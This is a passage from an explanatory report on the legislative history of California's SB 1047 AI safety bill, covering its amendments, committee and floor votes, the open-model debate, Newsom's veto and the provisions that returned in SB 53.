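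The protection for good-faith errors remained narrow after Wiener harmonised the two clauses. A developer had to report its mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it complied with the other duties. A company that discovered a dangerous capability six months after release could not have used this protection, although many unexpected capabilities come to light during wide use.

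On joint liability Wiener went further than the limits for extreme cases that he had offered at the hearing, and deleted the general rule.

Wiener also made enforcement discretionary by changing the wording on suits by the Attorney General from "shall commence" to "may bring". The Judiciary analysis had described such suits as optional even when the bill still said "shall". Wiener left the maximum penalties unchanged.

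The last two Senate amendments changed little else in the bill's core. The definitions and pre-training duties in the 16 May text are almost the same as those in the 16 April text, according to the California Legislature's print of 5 June, which shows the wording that the Assembly replaced.

### The second policy committee

The Governmental Organization Committee took up the revised bill a week after Wiener published it. On 23 April the committee voted 11 to 0 in favour, with five members not voting, according to LegiScan.

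It was the only policy committee to vote on the corrected text. Under the rules, the bill did not go back to the Judiciary Committee, so that committee's members would next vote on it on the Senate floor, unless they also sat on one of the later committees.

### Copies in other people's hands

The main public argument about the bill concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, published an essay against the bill in February. Jeremy Howard wrote a critical response for Answer.AI, which he had founded with Eric Ries, who had endorsed the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, went through the text closely and defended much of it but proposed fixes. The critics mainly objected that the developer of an open model cannot control or shut down copies on other people's computers. The relevant clauses barely changed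 between February and 16 May, so the objection applies about equally to every Senate version.

It is weakest on the shutdown duty, which the Judiciary staff had called a "kill switch". On the most natural reading, that duty did not extend to other people's computers. But the definition referred to computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which the bill defined to include any individual or organisation, so a worried developer could read it as covering everyone's computers.

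In June, the Assembly fixed the wording by naming the original developer and operators of computing clusters. In a staff analysis of 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". That was a fair description of the amended bill, but under the Senate's wording it would have depended on how a court read two words.

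The duties on release were a more serious problem for open models. A developer without an exemption would have to put reasonable safeguards against misuse in place and review its protections periodically, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. A company that has published a model's weights cannot update its filters or cut off a suspicious customer, as it could if it ran the model on its own servers, and a skilled user can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The word "reasonable" left room for argument, but no Senate version explained what safeguards would be enough for a model with public weights.

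The definition of a derivative model made this worse, because it set no limit on how much someone could change a model before it became their own responsibility. Suppose a company published a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a stranger then trained it further on biological data, using twice that much computing. The result would still have counted as a derivative model because it was a modified copy. The stranger would have escaped most of the duties, while the original developer would have had to take reasonable steps beforehand to prevent dangerous uses of the result. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* identifies derivative models as one of the bill's sticking points. In June the Assembly set the limit at 25 percent of the original computing, which in this example would be 3 × 10^25 operations.

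No version of the bill banned open models. The release duties applied only to covered models without an exemption. A developer that could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, even after others had modified the model, could have published the weights without meeting those duties. To a supporter of the bill, this was the right limit, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

Proving that a model qualified would have been difficult. The developer of an open model would have had to consider everything that skilled outsiders might add or remove, and then exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability with a margin for safety. Testing after training would have helped, but the critics had good reason to doubt that an open model above the threshold could meet that standard. In June, after the Senate had voted, the Assembly relaxed the standard to "reasonable assurance".

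## Appropriations, the floor vote and what followed

After two policy committees had considered what SB 1047 would do, the Senate Appropriations Committee had to consider what it would cost the state. On 6 May the committee voted 7 to 0 to place the bill on its suspense file, according to LegiScan. The suspense file is the list on which the committee holds costly bills until it decides on all of them at one hearing. Placing a bill there only postpones the decision, so the vote was not an endorsement of the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for that day lists Wiener as one of its seven members. The committee's agenda for the next hearing, on 16 May, shows that Angelique Ashby had taken his seat.

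### What the state would have to pay for

Three parts of the bill would have cost money: the Frontier Model Division, CalCompute and lawsuits by the Attorney General. Fees from developers were meant to fund the division, but nobody was known to have trained a covered model yet, so the state would probably have had to pay for the division's first months.

CalCompute could have become by far the largest expense. At the Governmental Organization Committee's hearing on 23 April, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said that Meta planned to buy 350,000 specialised chips for AI research, while Stanford's main AI lab had 68, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). A public cluster big enough to narrow that gap would have been expensive. But CalCompute depended on money in a later budget, so senators could vote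 for the bill without committing the state to build anything.

The Attorney General's costs would have depended on the number of lawsuits. Very few companies could afford to train a model above the threshold, and the April amendments had let the Attorney General decide whether to sue.

### The suspense hearing of 16 May

Anna Caballero, the committee's Democratic chair, opened the hearing by warning that the next couple of years would be difficult for the state budget. She allowed no testimony. She went through the bills alphabetically by author, and any bill she did not call stayed in committee, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024) covers 341 Senate bills. Among them was one of Wiener's other bills, on field tests for drugs, which the committee held back.

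Caballero reached SB 1047 near the end and said only that the committee would amend it, apparently at Wiener's request, to delete "specified provisions" about the Frontier Model Division. Giving the division less to do would have lowered its cost, and she had earlier thanked authors for working to reduce the cost of their bills.

The committee then passed the bill by 5 votes to 0. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that all five Democrats (Caballero, Ashby, Josh Becker, Steven Bradford and Aisha Wahab) voted yes. The two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote. Ashby, Caballero and Wahab had already voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee, so Becker and Bradford were the only new supporters.

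The Republicans' abstentions look deliberate. To save time, Caballero reused earlier roll calls for most bills, and for dozens of them she used one in which both Republicans had voted no. She called separate rolls for SB 1047 and for SB 942, Becker's bill on AI transparency, which also passed 5 to 0. Jones and Seyarto evidently did not want to treat SB 1047 like the bills they opposed, but they gave no reasons.

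### What senators had heard by then

Another Republican, Scott Wilk, who had abstained in the Judiciary Committee, told the Governmental Organization Committee in April that for many senators "a lot of this is over our heads". He had since been reading about AI and come to see it as potentially very dangerous. Because the federal government was not acting, he preferred to "err on the side of safety" and promised Wiener his vote.

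At the same hearing Wiener said he had removed the bill's general rule on joint liability because existing law already provided for joint liability, and he did not want the bill to seem to override that law. The deletion addressed Umberg's concern less fully than it appeared to. If existing law could make a firm that was slightly at fault pay all the damages, removing the rule did not change that.

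Ben Golombek, who spoke for CalChamber, objected among other things that the term "positive safety determinations" was vague. Wiener had replaced that term almost everywhere in the bill a week earlier, but Golombek's objection to vague standards still applied to the new text.

Few AI companies had taken a position in their own names. Wiener told the committee that several startups supported the bill and named one, Imbue, which had sent a letter of support without reservations. He said that Imbue "would be subject to this legislation". Its support was more meaningful because it expected to bear the costs. His statement also contradicted the promise in his February announcement that startups would have no new obligations. Ari Kagan, the founder of another AI startup, also spoke in favour and said he was advising on the bill.

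All nine opponents that the Judiciary Committee's staff had listed were trade associations. According to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, Google and Meta also objected directly while legislators were weighing the bill, arguing that it fundamentally misunderstood the industry.

### The floor vote of 21 May

Wiener was the only senator who spoke about SB 1047 when it reached the full Senate on 21 May. CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024), the transcript of the session, shows that the presiding senator, Steven Glazer, asked whether anyone else wanted to speak and then called the vote. Three senators besides the author spoke on the next bill, a ban on thick plastic grocery bags.

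Wiener said the bill was meant to promote responsible development of very powerful models and to increase competition and innovation. He said it had the support of two of the most cited machine-learning researchers of all time, meaning Hinton and Bengio. He repeated his February arguments about Congress and Biden's order. He also named the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce as a supporter, which showed that business was not united behind CalChamber.

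He told senators that developers would have to take "basic precautions, such as pre-deployment safety testing and cybersecurity protections". This was accurate but incomplete. Several of the most disputed duties began before training, and he did not mention the shutdown requirement, the certifications under penalty of perjury or the Frontier Model Division. He said that models above the threshold would currently cost more than $100 million to train, but the text before the Senate contained no cost test. A senator who relied on the speech alone could have thought the bill was less demanding and more firmly limited to rich companies than it was.

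Wiener also said that, after hearing from startups and open-source developers, he would keep amending the bill in the Assembly so that it affected only "the truly largest and most powerful models". Senators who had doubts about the bill's reach could therefore vote yes and expect him to narrow it later.

The bill passed by 32 votes to 1, with 21 needed. The other seven senators did not vote. As in committee, this withheld support without recording opposition. CalMatters' transcript gives the totals but not each senator's vote.

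Economic Security California Action (2024) said that the bill had "broad bipartisan support". The vote totals do not show whether any Republicans supported it, because Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats and could have cast all the yes votes.

In the same statement, Olle said that public demand for regulation had prevailed "amid heavy pushback from the tech industry". She welcomed the safety rules and gave equal attention to CalCompute, which she said the bill "will create", though its creation depended on a later budget.

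### From the Assembly to the veto

The Assembly changed the bill substantially, and some of the changes were stricter on developers. In June its privacy committee removed the limited duty exemption, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Every developer of a covered model would have to assess the risks and put safeguards in place, though fewer models would be covered under the new cost test.

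The committee also required audits by outside firms starting in 2028, which the Future of Life Institute had requested in the Senate without success. It let the Frontier Model Division change the computing threshold starting in 2027, as Umberg had suggested in April, and put the division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models.

CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which tracks the bill's successive texts, shows that the August amendments abolished the division and split up its work. Developers would report safety incidents to the Attorney General, while the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's administrative departments, would update the threshold with the board's approval. The amendments also replaced the certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement of compliance, which met one of the industry's oldest objections.

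The August amendments also changed the limit on release. The June version had forbidden a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable critical harm. The August version forbade release only if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause or "materially" enable such harm, which would have been harder to show. But the amendments brought the first compulsory audits forward by two years, to 2026. A consortium would now design a framework for the CalCompute cluster and report to the Legislature, again only if a budget paid for the work.

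The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the Senate vote as 29 to 9. The California Legislature's history of the bill records 30 to 9, probably because one senator added a vote after the first count.

Opposition had become much more open since May. The number of senators voting no rose from one to nine, but the number who did not vote yes rose only from eight to ten. Most of the new opponents had therefore probably abstained in May. They may have objected to the bill all along, or the companies' summer campaign against it may have persuaded them.

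Wiener called the final bill a "light touch" measure that turned the largest companies' voluntary promises into law. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said it reflected months of work with industry, academics and open-source developers. Olle wanted to hold "Big Tech accountable" for its power. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the votes showed that lawmakers understood "exactly what is at stake", though Wilk's admission in April suggests that some had found the subject difficult.

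Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. CalChamber had made a similar argument in March. Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor's criticisms conflicted with each other and that he would have welcomed them while he could still change the bill. Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety, and Olle blamed the influence of a rich industry.

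The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate's August vote on the bill met that threshold, but the Assembly's fell six short, and neither house attempted an override.

### What returned in SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. That July he amended it to reflect the recommendations of the working group Newsom had convened after the veto. The Senate had already passed an earlier version 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's office again described the bill as putting companies' voluntary commitments into law. The description fit SB 53 better than SB 1047, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report what goes wrong. It does not forbid them to train or release a model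 the state might consider too dangerous.

The new law took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours in every case.

| Provision the Senate passed in May 2024 | What happened to it in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Returned |
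| Written safety protocol | Returned for the largest companies, which must publish it |
| Reports of safety incidents | Returned, with longer deadlines for most incidents |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Returned |
| CalCompute | Returned, with a consortium to plan it |
| Frontier Model Division | Did not return |
| Certification under penalty of perjury | Did not return |
| Ban on training or release where an unreasonable risk remains | Did not return |
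| Ability to carry out a full shutdown | Did not return |
| Customer checks and price rules for computing clusters | Did not return |
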